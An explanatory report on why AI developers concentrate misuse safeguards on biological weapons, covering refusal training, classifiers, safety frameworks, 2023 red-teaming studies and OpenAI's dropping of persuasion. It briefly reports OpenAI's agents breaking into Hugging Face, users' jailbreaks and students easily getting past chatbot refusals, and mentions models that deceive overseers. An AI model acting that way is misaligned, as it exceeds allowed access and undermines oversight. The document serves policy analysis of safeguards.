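# Why frontier AI developers concentrate their misuse safeguards on biological weapons

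## Misuse safeguards and the signs that they concentrate on biology

Misuse safeguards are measures that AI developers use to stop or detect people who want a model's help to do harm. Since 2023, Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) have directed more of their filters, expert testing and formal danger levels at biological and chemical weapons than at most other kinds of misuse. Protection against cyberattacks caught up or moved ahead only in 2026.

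The focus on biology needs explaining because a general-purpose model can help with many kinds of harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides malicious use into four groups: criminal use of AI-generated content (scams, fraud, blackmail, non-consensual sexual imagery), influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. It gives them roughly equal space, at five to seven pages each. Criminal use is well documented, though systematic data on its prevalence and severity remain scarce. For biology, the report cites tests instead. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because pre-release testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In this field, a novice is someone with basic scientific training but no specialist skill.

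In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic called the presence of biology in every frontier developer's safety policy "striking—but not necessarily intuitive" and said it understood why someone might doubt that biology should be a priority.

### How a developer protects a model

The innermost layer is refusal training, in which the developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests so that the model itself refuses. This layer can cover every subject that the developer's usage policy forbids, but it sometimes fails. Users look for wordings and tricks, known as jailbreaks, that draw out a harmful answer anyway, and the quality of refusals varies from one model to the next. For example, Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that the new model mishandled single harmful requests somewhat more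 often than other recent Claude models. (A system card is the document on tests and risks that a developer publishes alongside a model.)

Classifiers are separate models that check prompts and answers as they pass to and from the main model, and block or flag those on forbidden subjects. If a user gets the main model to produce a forbidden answer, a classifier can still block it. Classifiers use additional computing power and produce false positives, which are legitimate requests blocked by mistake.

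Account monitoring works more slowly. Staff and automated tools look for patterns of misuse across a platform, and the developer then warns or bans the accounts involved. Anthropic monitors use of all its models this way. The method suits harms that no single message reveals. For example, five hundred polite letters to pensioners from the same account look suspicious, even if each letter looks harmless by itself.

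Some safeguards restrict who can use a model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser limits, and Anthropic offers it only to people and organisations it has vetted. Anthropic runs a verification programme for life scientists and plans a similar one for security researchers. It vets users because both fields are dual-use, meaning that a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner may need some of the same knowledge.

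Developers stack these layers because they assume each will sometimes fail. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes this "defense in depth", with one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before its public release.

A developer's safety framework determines how strong the layers must be. It is a published policy that lists the dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and the protection each one triggers. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company piloted such a policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. By December 2025, twelve had published theirs, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

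A developer first describes a threat model, meaning a plausible path from the AI model to severe harm. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that path becomes a real concern, and tests each new model against it. If a model reaches the threshold, or if the tests can no longer rule this out, the developer turns on stronger safeguards. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI policy research institute GovAI, Anthropic originally tied its thresholds to bundles of protections called AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and promised to pause development if it could not put the next bundle in place. The company rewrote that policy in February 2026 but still uses the name ASL-3 for the protections it first activated in May 2025.

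Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, sets two weapons thresholds. The lower one, CB-1, covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. A model at this level gets the ASL-3 protections: classifiers at least as robust as Anthropic's first ones, exemptions for trusted users, security controls against theft of the model, and continual attempts to break the safeguards. Those attempts include red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful help from the model, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding weaknesses. The higher threshold, CB-2, covers models that can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit to develop novel weapons.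 Anthropic judged in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 and, "with some uncertainty", that it fell short of CB-2.

Thresholds of this kind are based on uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with the tools available without it. The three developers measure uplift against different baselines. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, in its threshold for novel weapons, uses the best AI models of 2023. None of these baselines includes today's competing models, so a developer cannot argue that its model stays below the threshold merely because a rival's model helps just as much.

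### Looking for the effort without the accounts

Spending would be the clearest evidence of concentration, but none of the three developers appears to publish its safeguard spending by type of misuse. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring takes about 20% of compute overhead. That figure covers all domains and isn't limited to misuse, since OpenAI also monitors what its models do of their own accord inside the company.

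That leaves proxies, each with its own defects. The easiest one to measure is which subjects each framework covers. In METR's survey, eleven of the twelve policies cover biological or chemical weapons in some form. The exception is Cohere, whose policy deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination and insecure code. Ten policies list cyberattacks outright, and Cohere's coverage of malware arguably makes eleven. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA list manipulation or persuasion, and no policy in the table lists fraud as a threat model. By this measure, biology shares first place with cyber, well ahead of every other subject.

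The subjects on such a list do not all get equal weight, however. METR counted cyber operations among the subjects of Anthropic's earlier policy, version 2.2. In the 2026 version, only two thresholds for misuse by outsiders name a specific kind of weapon, and both concern chemical and biological weapons. The other thresholds concern misaligned AI systems and automated research. The thresholds also no longer include nuclear and radiological weapons, which version 2.2 grouped with biology under the heading CBRN. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, the evaluations under the policy likewise cover chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment, but not cyber operations.

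OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a broader list of capabilities: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical, the more dangerous level, also needs them during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, explains that a model at High in biology and chemistry needs security controls, as well as misuse safeguards if outsiders will use it. The commentary expresses moderate worry about the thresholds, especially the cyber ones. Google DeepMind has thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels, for misuse in CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation.

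| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025; rewrite under way in August 2026 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, as METR described it in December 2025 |
| Misuse domains with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation |
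| First biological threshold | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Meaningful help to novices with known threats | Uplift to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm at severe scale |
| Latest position | General-release model has safeguards for biology and cyber (September 2026) | Astra is the first model at Critical, in cyber (September 2026) | Manipulation stands beside CBRN and cyber as a misuse domain (December 2025) |

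Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. They caution that a company may not do what its policy says. They also found that the policies concentrate on categories fixed in advance, such as CBRN and cyber, and that most companies score near zero on commitments to look for risks they have not yet identified. If so, the list of categories may persist partly because most companies have no regular way to add new kinds of misuse.

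Classifiers are better evidence, because a developer that runs them has to accept extra computation and annoyed customers. Anthropic clearly used them for biology first. When it activated ASL-3 with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it aimed the new deployment measures narrowly at CBRN weapons. In September 2025 the Opus 4 family was still the only one with these real-time classifiers. That month, refusal training and account monitoring applied to requests for help with fraud and pathogens alike, but the pathogen requests also went through a filter.

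A year later the difference between biology and cyber had largely disappeared. Fable 5.1 blocks risky work in both fields. Anthropic kept the biological safeguards from the previous model, Fable 5, and reworked the cyber ones. Because the new model was more capable, Anthropic accepted that the cyber safeguards would still block some harmless requests. OpenAI moved in the same direction. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for stronger safeguards: the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and early signs that its coming model Astra might reach Critical in cyber. By September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach Critical.

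System cards allow a rougher count. The CBRN section of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 contained about ten kinds of evaluation, and its threat models centred on biology. In the September 2026 card, chemical and biological evaluations take up 16 pages, cyber evaluations 14, and autonomous influence campaigns two. The cyber chapter includes separate tests of how much the safeguards cover and how well they resist attack, while the chemical and biological part has no separate heading for such tests. Fraud has no heading, although some of the general tests of harmful requests may well include it. Page counts are a crude measure, because one trial in which experts grade the work of human volunteers can cost more than a dozen automated tests and take up less space.

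Like the thresholds, bug bounties suggest that safeguards concentrate on biology. Anthropic's policy lists them among the ASL-3 protections, which the chemical and biological thresholds require, and makes no similar commitment for fraud or influence operations.

The proxies so far measure inputs, but one piece of outside evidence concerns results. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research group FAR.AI, found that weaknesses in biology disappeared between two versions of one developer's model, while those in four other domains remained. A developer that fixed biology first would produce that pattern, but a single pair of models is weak evidence about an industry.

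Anthropic disputes that it neglects other misuse. It wrote in September 2025 that it invests "considerable resources" in studying what AI means for cybersecurity and in gathering intelligence on people who use its platform for fraud, malware and influence operations. The statement is unaudited, but it exposes a weakness in the proxies, because counting thresholds and classifiers misses the work of investigators who trace a fraud ring. A company could in principle spend more on those investigators than on its biological filter, and biology would still rank first on the proxies. The evidence therefore shows that the formal and most restrictive measures were applied to biology first and were extended to cyber in 2026, while most other misuse is still handled through refusal training and account monitoring. It does not show that developers spend most on biology.

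### Four explanations and what each predicts

Developers say they concentrate on biology because it ranks highest by expected harm, the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. Anthropic gave two reasons for its ranking: an attack with a virus could spread far beyond its first target, and cheaper, more standardised laboratory supplies have lowered the barriers to an attack. The company describes the danger as one of low probability and high impact, so the ranking depends almost entirely on the size of the damage. If this account is right, independent forecasters should also rank biological attack at or near the top. Developers would tighten or relax safeguards as evidence came in on how much models help attackers, and would rank cyber threats higher once models could do damage on a similar scale. If a developer kept protections in place after the evidence that models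 help attackers had weakened, that would count against this account, unless the developer could show that the remaining uncertainty justified them.

A less flattering explanation is that developers may focus on biology because they can test for it. This would be a case of the streetlight effect, in which people search where it is easiest to look. Anthropic gives a similar reason for limiting its automated research threshold to AI research for now, saying that this domain is partly chosen because it is "more tractable to assess" than others. If this explanation is right, developers should tend to set thresholds where they can test a model and compare its score with an expert's. That would favor cyber, where an attack on a test system either works or does not, over persuasion, where the harm depends on how real people respond. Anthropic met this difficulty when it tested Mythos 5.1 on influence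 campaigns. A version of the model without safeguards scored in the range of a threshold for harmful manipulation, which the company maintains outside its Responsible Scaling Policy, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy and the targets were simulated.

One possible explanation is that some subjects are easier to filter than others. A classifier works best when the forbidden material is narrow and few honest users need it, so we would expect developers to introduce real-time blocking first in such subjects. Where honest and harmful requests look alike, we would expect them to rely on monitoring and vetted access or accept many false positives. Fraud is a hard case because a scam and a sales letter may differ only in whether the product exists. Ease of filtering explains the choice of classifiers better than the choice of thresholds, since a company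 can write a threshold for a danger it has no good way to filter. If ease of filtering were the only reason for the concentration, frameworks should therefore cover a wider range of dangers than filters do.

The remaining possible explanation is political and institutional salience: governments worried about biological weapons, legislators asked about them, and companies that shared advisers and testing partners arrived at the same list. If this is right, companies should use similar categories and phrasing, and to some extent they do. Anthropic's threshold describes people with "basic technical backgrounds", OpenAI's anyone with "a basic relevant technical background", and the Abu Dhabi company G42's a person with only introductory experience of biology. Similar wording could also come from companies reading the same evidence, so timing is the better test. If salience drives the ranking,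 changes should follow hearings, summits and government partnerships more closely than test results, and the priority should remain even if the evidence that first supported it no longer does. Law may now help the priority persist. California and the European Union both have rules on safety frameworks, and when OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May to show how it meets them, it kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

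These accounts can all be partly true, and some facts barely help to distinguish them. The lack of a threshold for fraud fits all of them, because a single fraud is not a catastrophe, the total harm from fraud is hard to measure, its text is hard to filter, and it was never the subject of a summit on weapons. Cyber in 2026 is more informative. Developers filtered it that year even though defenders and attackers ask a model many of the same questions, which is hard to explain if developers choose safeguards by ease of filtering. Nuclear weapons are the opposite case, because the subject is narrow and governments guard it closely, but a lone user with a chatbot still lacks the fissile material. A developer that builds a nuclear filter while ranking nuclear risk below biological risk is probably responding to ease of filtering or to government demand.

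## The 2023 tests and Senate testimony that put biological weapons first

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld its full GPT-2 language model and published only a much smaller version because it feared misuse. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement, lists four malicious applications: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing. It mentions biotechnology only as a field that has long debated what researchers should publish. Dario Amodei co-wrote the announcement. Four years later, as chief executive of Anthropic, he warned the US Senate about biology above all.

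GPT-2's abilities explain much of the difference. It could write a page or more of plausible prose, but it did poorly on highly technical subjects and sometimes described fires burning under water. It might have helped a propagandist but would have been nearly useless to someone building a weapon.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and published the full model after nine months, while its staff watched forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported that some users discussed misusing GPT-2, but found no direct misuse on public forums and little sign that these users had the skill for it. It warned that state-backed groups would be harder to observe. OpenAI still had reason for caution, reporting that 72% of one group of readers judged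 GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles. But by then more than five groups had replicated the model, so holding it back protected less and less. OpenAI could at least look for misuse before relaxing the safeguard, because propaganda has to reach the public to work, whereas a weapons project can stay hidden until someone uses the weapon.

The best-known early link between AI and weapons of mass destruction was chemical. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, convened a security conference that considered how drug-discovery software could be misused. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues started with a thought experiment for the conference and then ran it on a computer, as they describe in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). Two of them worked for a drug company whose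 software, MegaSyn, proposed new medicines. They made it favour toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. It produced 40,000 substances in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac, including the nerve agent VX and many unknown compounds, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. A later review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, notes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a drug-design model but left open whether the new compounds were as toxic as the software predicted. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguished the risk that language models could make existing weapons accessible to more people from the risk that specialised biological design tools could let skilled groups make worse ones. He cited the VX experiment and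 then argued that biological agents might be more dangerous than chemical ones because some of them spread from person to person. MegaSyn resembles the design tools, so the experiment provided no evidence for the claim about language models, which is the basis for the safeguards that developers later built for novices.

### Anthropic's project with Gryphon Scientific

Work on that claim began in February 2023, when Gryphon Scientific, an American biosecurity consultancy, started testing language models. *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande, 2023), submitted to a Senate forum, says that Anthropic originally approached the firm to red-team its models. Gryphon staff with advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and decades of biosecurity experience wrote several dozen questions covering a weapons project from start to finish. They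 asked each question at least ten times because a model's answers can vary.

The models often made mistakes or invented facts, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time, and a few critical ones nearly always. Gryphon and the developers then put more than a dozen questions to versions that simulated the models of several months or a year earlier, and these did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that his team would probably have judged the risk low a year before the study, and that models that could truly help an attacker might already be available a year after it.

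Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, published on 26 July 2023, describes a six-month project that included more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts. The experts used a secure version of the model without the monitoring that applied to the public one. Anthropic found that the model produced expert-level knowledge rarely in most of the areas studied but frequently in others. The company thought that an unprotected model could already help an attacker work faster than with the internet alone. It called this effect "likely small today, but growing relatively fast".

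Anthropic withheld the questions, the scores and the experts' names, and briefed governments and other laboratories privately. The secrecy is easy to defend, because a detailed account of where a model helps would help an attacker. But it meant that outsiders had to trust the comparison with the internet. Anthropic had not yet measured it, and listed a test against a search engine among the experiments it still wanted to run.

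The project led to safeguards at once. Anthropic found that changes in training reduced harmful answers and that classifiers made it harder to collect the many accurate pieces of information an attacker would need. It said it had deployed such protections in its public model, almost two years before it activated ASL-3. It described biology as a "test project" for a method it meant to use on many subjects. Through workshops with more than 20 experts, Gryphon helped Anthropic consider a wider range of biological scenarios, but not other kinds of misuse.

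### A classroom exercise at MIT

In June 2023, Soice, Rocha and colleagues described an hour-long exercise from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology course in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* Three groups of three or four people, none with graduate-level training in science, asked chatbots to help them plan how to cause a pandemic. The groups reported that the chatbots had named four candidate pathogens and outlined how someone might obtain them. Soice and colleagues concluded that once scientists credibly identify a pandemic agent, language models will put it within reach of many people, including some with little laboratory experience.

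That conclusion goes well beyond what an hour of conversation with no lab work can support. Sandbrink pointed out that the exercise had no comparison group searching for the same information on the internet. The students could also use search engines on their own devices while a shared computer ran the chatbots. The results therefore don't show what the chatbots added beyond what a search would have found. Soice and colleagues acknowledged the limits of their work, which they called a "qualitative classroom exercise". They noted that the students had already heard experts discuss biological risk, and wrote that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic.

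The exercise is better evidence about safeguards than about uplift. The chatbots answered most questions freely, and the students easily got past the occasional refusals. A comparison group would not change that finding. Whether or not the chatbots provided uplift, the finding supported the recommendation that independent specialists test large models before release.

### The White House commitments and the Senate hearing

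On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, listed in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The first commitment was to red-team new models. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists five subjects to which the companies would give "significant attention". Biological, chemical and radiological risks come first, followed by cyber capabilities, the effects of tool use, self-replication, and societal risks such as bias. A separate commitment to label AI-generated content covered fake audio and images, a concern similar to those raised in 2019. The document does not say that the order is a ranking, and it set no threshold for when a company would have to act.

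Amodei testified four days later. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he sorted the risks of AI by when they would arrive. He listed privacy, bias, misinformation and propaganda among the short-term risks, and loss of control over autonomous systems among the long-term ones. He wanted the senators to concentrate on the medium term, two to three years away, when AI's better scientific ability might allow people to misuse it "in the domains of cybersecurity, nuclear technology, chemistry, and especially biology".

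He said that some steps in making a biological weapon require specialist knowledge that cannot be found on Google or in textbooks. Models could already fill in some of these steps, "incompletely and unreliably". If progress continued at the same rate and nobody put appropriate safeguards in place, he saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two to three years. Many more people would then have the technical ability to carry out a large-scale attack.

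*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records Amodei repeating the forecast almost word for word at the hearing, but without the condition about safeguards, although he mentioned Anthropic's own protections a moment later. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing and had read the testimony beforehand, had already shortened the forecast in his opening remarks, saying that some of the most severe biological dangers were two years away and that it might be less. He also called the new White House commitments "unspecific and unenforceable".

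TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) reported that senators of both parties expressed alarm. The idea that a new medium would spread weapons knowledge was already familiar in Washington. Senator Dianne Feinstein campaigned against bomb recipes on the early internet in the spring of 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, according to Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023).

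### Priority before measurement

On the public record, biology became the priority before any controlled trial had established uplift. Anthropic approached a biosecurity firm before it had results from the project, and Amodei noted in his testimony that Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, had raised similar concerns in the Senate in March. In December, Casagrande still described the lack of a sufficiently large comparison as a major shortcoming. He reported a preliminary RAND experiment, run with Gryphon, in which teams with a model planned the operational side of an attack significantly better than teams with only the internet, but not the scientific side. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) notes that RAND's published version found no significant difference. OpenAI published its own trial at the end of January 2024, and Semafor reported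 the result as "at most" a slight risk.

So measured uplift cannot explain why companies turned to biology in 2023. They still had grounds to act. Waiting for a trial to confirm a harm that could kill millions is poor policy, especially when the first response is more testing and some extra training. The companies also had weaker evidence from expert judgement and from the clear improvement of newer models over older ones. The extrapolation from that evidence is more doubtful. Gryphon measured whether answers were correct, not whether a person could act on them. Peppin and colleagues stress that getting information is an early step in a long process, and that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill.

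This episode is evidence against the streetlight explanation, that developers focus on biology because it is easy to test. Biology was hard to test in early 2023, when Anthropic needed scarce specialists, a secure interface and months of work before it had repeatable tests. Those tests may have made biology convenient later, but convenience does not explain why Anthropic chose it in the first place. Ease of filtering is also a weak explanation, because Anthropic presented its classifiers' success as something it had found during the project.

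Expected harm and political salience could both explain why biological weapons came first, and we cannot cleanly separate the two using the documents. Amodei argued from expected harm when he justified giving national security risks top priority in testing by "the mix of imminence and severity of threat", but he offered no probabilities and did not show that biology outranked cyber. Anthropic also wrote that national security was an area "governments are naturally familiar with" and therefore a good place for companies and officials to work together. But the company had advocated for the White House commitments and briefed officials on its results before the hearing, so government concern came partly from what companies had told the government.

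Amodei gave one more reason. He thought the long-term threat from autonomous AI was too abstract for policymakers to approach directly and that more imminent risks could "serve as practice for them". Anthropic likewise expected its red-teaming methods to help with later problems such as deception by models. Work on biological risks could therefore help prepare for these longer-term problems in a way that work on fraud or spam would not obviously have done.

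### The biosecurity specialists and their funders

The specialists whom companies consulted came from an established field that grew up around the Geneva Protocol of 1925 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and later around the attacks by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, the anthrax letters in the United States, and natural epidemics. In November 2023 the Center for Health Security (2023), a biosecurity centre at Johns Hopkins University, brought together 51 people, including staff from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, officials from the White House and five US departments, and employees of Gryphon, RAND and MIT. The meeting took place four months after the Senate hearing, so it cannot have caused the priority given to biological weapons, but it shows how closely connected the people who set the agenda were.

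A more serious charge is that donors steered the agenda by funding a supply of pandemic experts, whom companies and officials then found when they looked for experts on catastrophe. For example, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has supported work on both AI risk and biosecurity, funded Sandbrink's doctoral research. The reply is that these experts had studied the threat for years before chatbots existed. Access to dangerous information was already an established concern in the biosecurity literature, and Soice and colleagues date the recognition that companies should screen synthetic DNA orders to 2006.

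Sandbrink is a poor example of a researcher whose donor determined his conclusions, since he was the one who objected to the missing comparison group and he called the risks he described "still largely speculative". But a funder can shape an agenda without influencing anyone's conclusions, by supporting research on one danger and leaving another without specialists. A fair test of whether this happened would compare the money and expertise available for biology with what was available for fraud or sexual abuse, and a single disclosed grant is not enough to make that comparison. The reply is also incomplete, because years of work on biological weapons qualify someone to judge how hard they are to make, but the question in 2023 was how much a language model changes that difficulty, and the specialists were almost as new to that question as everyone else.

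Peppin and colleagues place more of the responsibility on the press. They say a flurry of reports, often featuring chief executives and heads of think tanks, drew policymakers' attention and contributed to the biological provisions in the US executive order of October 2023. Peppin and two of his co-authors work at Cohere, the only company in METR's survey whose safety policy leaves out biological weapons, which may bear on their scepticism.

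### The forecast three years later

The two to three years in Amodei's forecast ended between July 2025 and July 2026. The forecast is hard to grade because it assumed no added safeguards, and Anthropic and other developers did add them. If no AI-assisted attack occurred in that period, the safeguards may have worked, the models may have been too weak, or nobody capable may have tried. Tests on models without their usual protections are more informative.

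Those tests suggest that Amodei was right that models would become more helpful, but probably expected too much help too soon. In March 2025, Anthropic reported a small controlled study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave novices some uplift, but even the best plan from a participant using the model contained critical mistakes that would have made it fail. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic placed at CB-1 in September 2026, comes close to the forecast. However, CB-1 is defined by significant help, which is less than filling in every missing step, and Anthropic both made the forecast and graded the model.

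The warnings have continued. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft jointly appealed to Congress over biological weapons, as reported in Fortune's *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (2026). A month later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described a survey of 272 researchers on AI-enabled weapons and mass harm, a category that includes more than biology. They put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 12%, even with efforts to prevent it. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. In September, Semafor's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (2026) quoted an AI safety expert who warned of a coming "'Mythos' moment for AI and Bio". The expert was comparing a future turning point in biology to the one in cybersecurity marked by Anthropic's model that can find vulnerabilities in most software.

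## OpenAI's 2025 selection criteria and the removal of persuasion

In December 2023, OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which tracked four kinds of capability: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion, and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act and sustain itself without human help. OpenAI (2023) rated all four on the same scale, from Low to Critical, and promised to release only models that scored Medium or below with safeguards in place. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list and published the five criteria it now used to choose which capabilities to track.

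The 2023 persuasion scale measured how much skilled human effort a model could replace at almost no cost. A Low model was as persuasive as a poor article. A Medium model matched a newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with a typical stranger, which OpenAI thought would already help biased journalists, get-out-the-vote campaigns and scammers. A High model would match a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. A Critical model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI called these levels speculative, but it also said that in choosing its four risk categories it had tried to find the minimal set of tripwires for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision.

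### The five criteria

Under version 2 of the framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets all five criteria. The risk must be plausible, meaning OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm. It must be measurable with tests that OpenAI can build or adopt and that closely track the potential for that harm. It must be severe, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must be net new, meaning the same attackers could not have done the same harm at the same scale and cost with the tools of about 2021. Finally, it must be instantaneous or irremediable, so that people either feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to repair it.

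OpenAI credits Meta's safety framework as a partial source for these criteria. Such borrowing between companies could help explain why developers' lists look so alike.

OpenAI's five criteria determine which subjects go on the list, but they do not rank them. None of them measures how likely an attack is. Plausibility requires only a credible path, so a risk with a one in a million chance can meet this criterion as easily as one with a one in ten chance. The criteria therefore cover only one of the two factors in expected harm, the size of the damage.

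Where OpenAI openly ranks dangers, it ranks them by severity. It builds safeguards against both chemical and biological threats but, according to a footnote, prioritizes biological tests because biological threats could do more damage. It uses the results of those tests as the indicator for the whole chemical and biological category. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent became the first OpenAI model to receive High safeguards in that category. Relying on biological tests saves effort but could miss a model that became dangerous in chemistry first.

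Although nuclear weapons could cause severe harm, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a second list, the Research Categories, for dangers that do not yet meet the criteria for the first. It reasoned that building a working weapon takes fissile material, special equipment and classified expertise, so a chatbot removes only some of the obstacles. It added that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting because so much of the knowledge is secret. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous nuclear requests and tests whether they do. It plans to prioritize research on nuclear risks over research on radiological ones because it expects nuclear risks to be much more severe.

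The nuclear decision makes the streetlight effect at least partly a matter of policy, because a risk can be enormous and still lose its threshold if the company can't test for it. OpenAI can reasonably reply that a threshold nobody can test will never trigger a safeguard. Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes the tracked subjects as established areas with "mature evaluations". But maturity depends partly on where a company has already spent its effort, so a subject with few tests will have trouble qualifying for more.

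### Biology, cyber and persuasion compared

OpenAI published its overall decisions but not its judgement on each criterion. It tracks biology and cyber, which means it judged that both meet all five criteria. In the table below, "OpenAI" marks a position that the company stated or that follows from its decision to track a subject, and "Inference" marks a judgement that goes beyond what OpenAI published.

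| Criterion | Biology | Cyber | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | OpenAI: yes. Novices could create known threats, which makes terror attacks more likely. | OpenAI: yes. Automation could remove the bottlenecks that limit attackers. | Inference: yes for swaying an election; the path from there to mass death is longer and less certain. |
| Measurable | OpenAI: yes. Experts wrote tests for each stage of a weapons project. Inference: tests of knowledge are easier than tests of practical ability. | OpenAI: yes. Inference: the easiest of the three. | Inference: yes for changes in opinion and small donations; much harder for effects on a whole society. |
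| Severe | OpenAI: yes. A novel agent could kill millions. | OpenAI: yes. Attacks on military or industrial systems could lead to catastrophe. | OpenAI: no. The risks do not fit its definition. Inference: the answer depends on whether political damage counts. |
| Net new | OpenAI: yes, compared with the tools of 2021. | OpenAI: yes. Inference: weakest at High, where the danger is more of the attacks that already happen. | Inference: partly. Propaganda is old, but skilled one-to-one conversation with millions of people was never cheap. |
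| Instantaneous or irremediable | OpenAI: yes. Society has few safeguards against a novel agent. Inference: an epidemic takes time to spread, so it qualifies as irremediable. | OpenAI: yes. Inference: mixed, because defenders can repair many systems. | Inference: usually no, because opinions can change back; an election result may be hard to reverse. |

Biology meets the severity criterion most easily. The measurement criterion is harder to meet, because a model's correct answers do not guarantee practical help. Uplift trials are meant to solve this problem.

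Under a strict reading, cyber also has trouble meeting the criteria. OpenAI's High threshold covers models that automate attacks, and the danger it describes is a larger volume of existing cyberattacks. OpenAI is concerned with the combined harm of these attacks, so no single one has to kill thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A persuasion campaign also works through small effects on many people that add up.

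AI self-improvement, the third tracked category, has an even less direct path to harm. OpenAI tracks it because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities could have severe consequences that are hard to predict. If OpenAI had accepted such an open-ended path for persuasion, it could have kept persuasion on the list too. The criteria therefore leave a good deal to judgement, even though they read like a checklist.

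### OpenAI's reasons and the critics' case

OpenAI stated that persuasion risks do not fit the criteria, citing its definition of severe harm, and added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, and through limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying. Its investigators would keep looking for influence operations. It also cited its work on C2PA, an industry standard for recording where images and other media come from, and its support for legislation on the same subject in Florida and California.

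Version 2 kept parts of the old persuasion category under other headings. In 2023, OpenAI planned to include deception and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up information or access, in its persuasion tests. Version 2 places models that deceive their overseers in a research category on undermining safeguards, and social engineering in another on long-range autonomy. Both categories concern what a model might do of its own accord. Version 2 no longer covers a person using a model to manipulate other people, which is the part of persuasion that counts as misuse.

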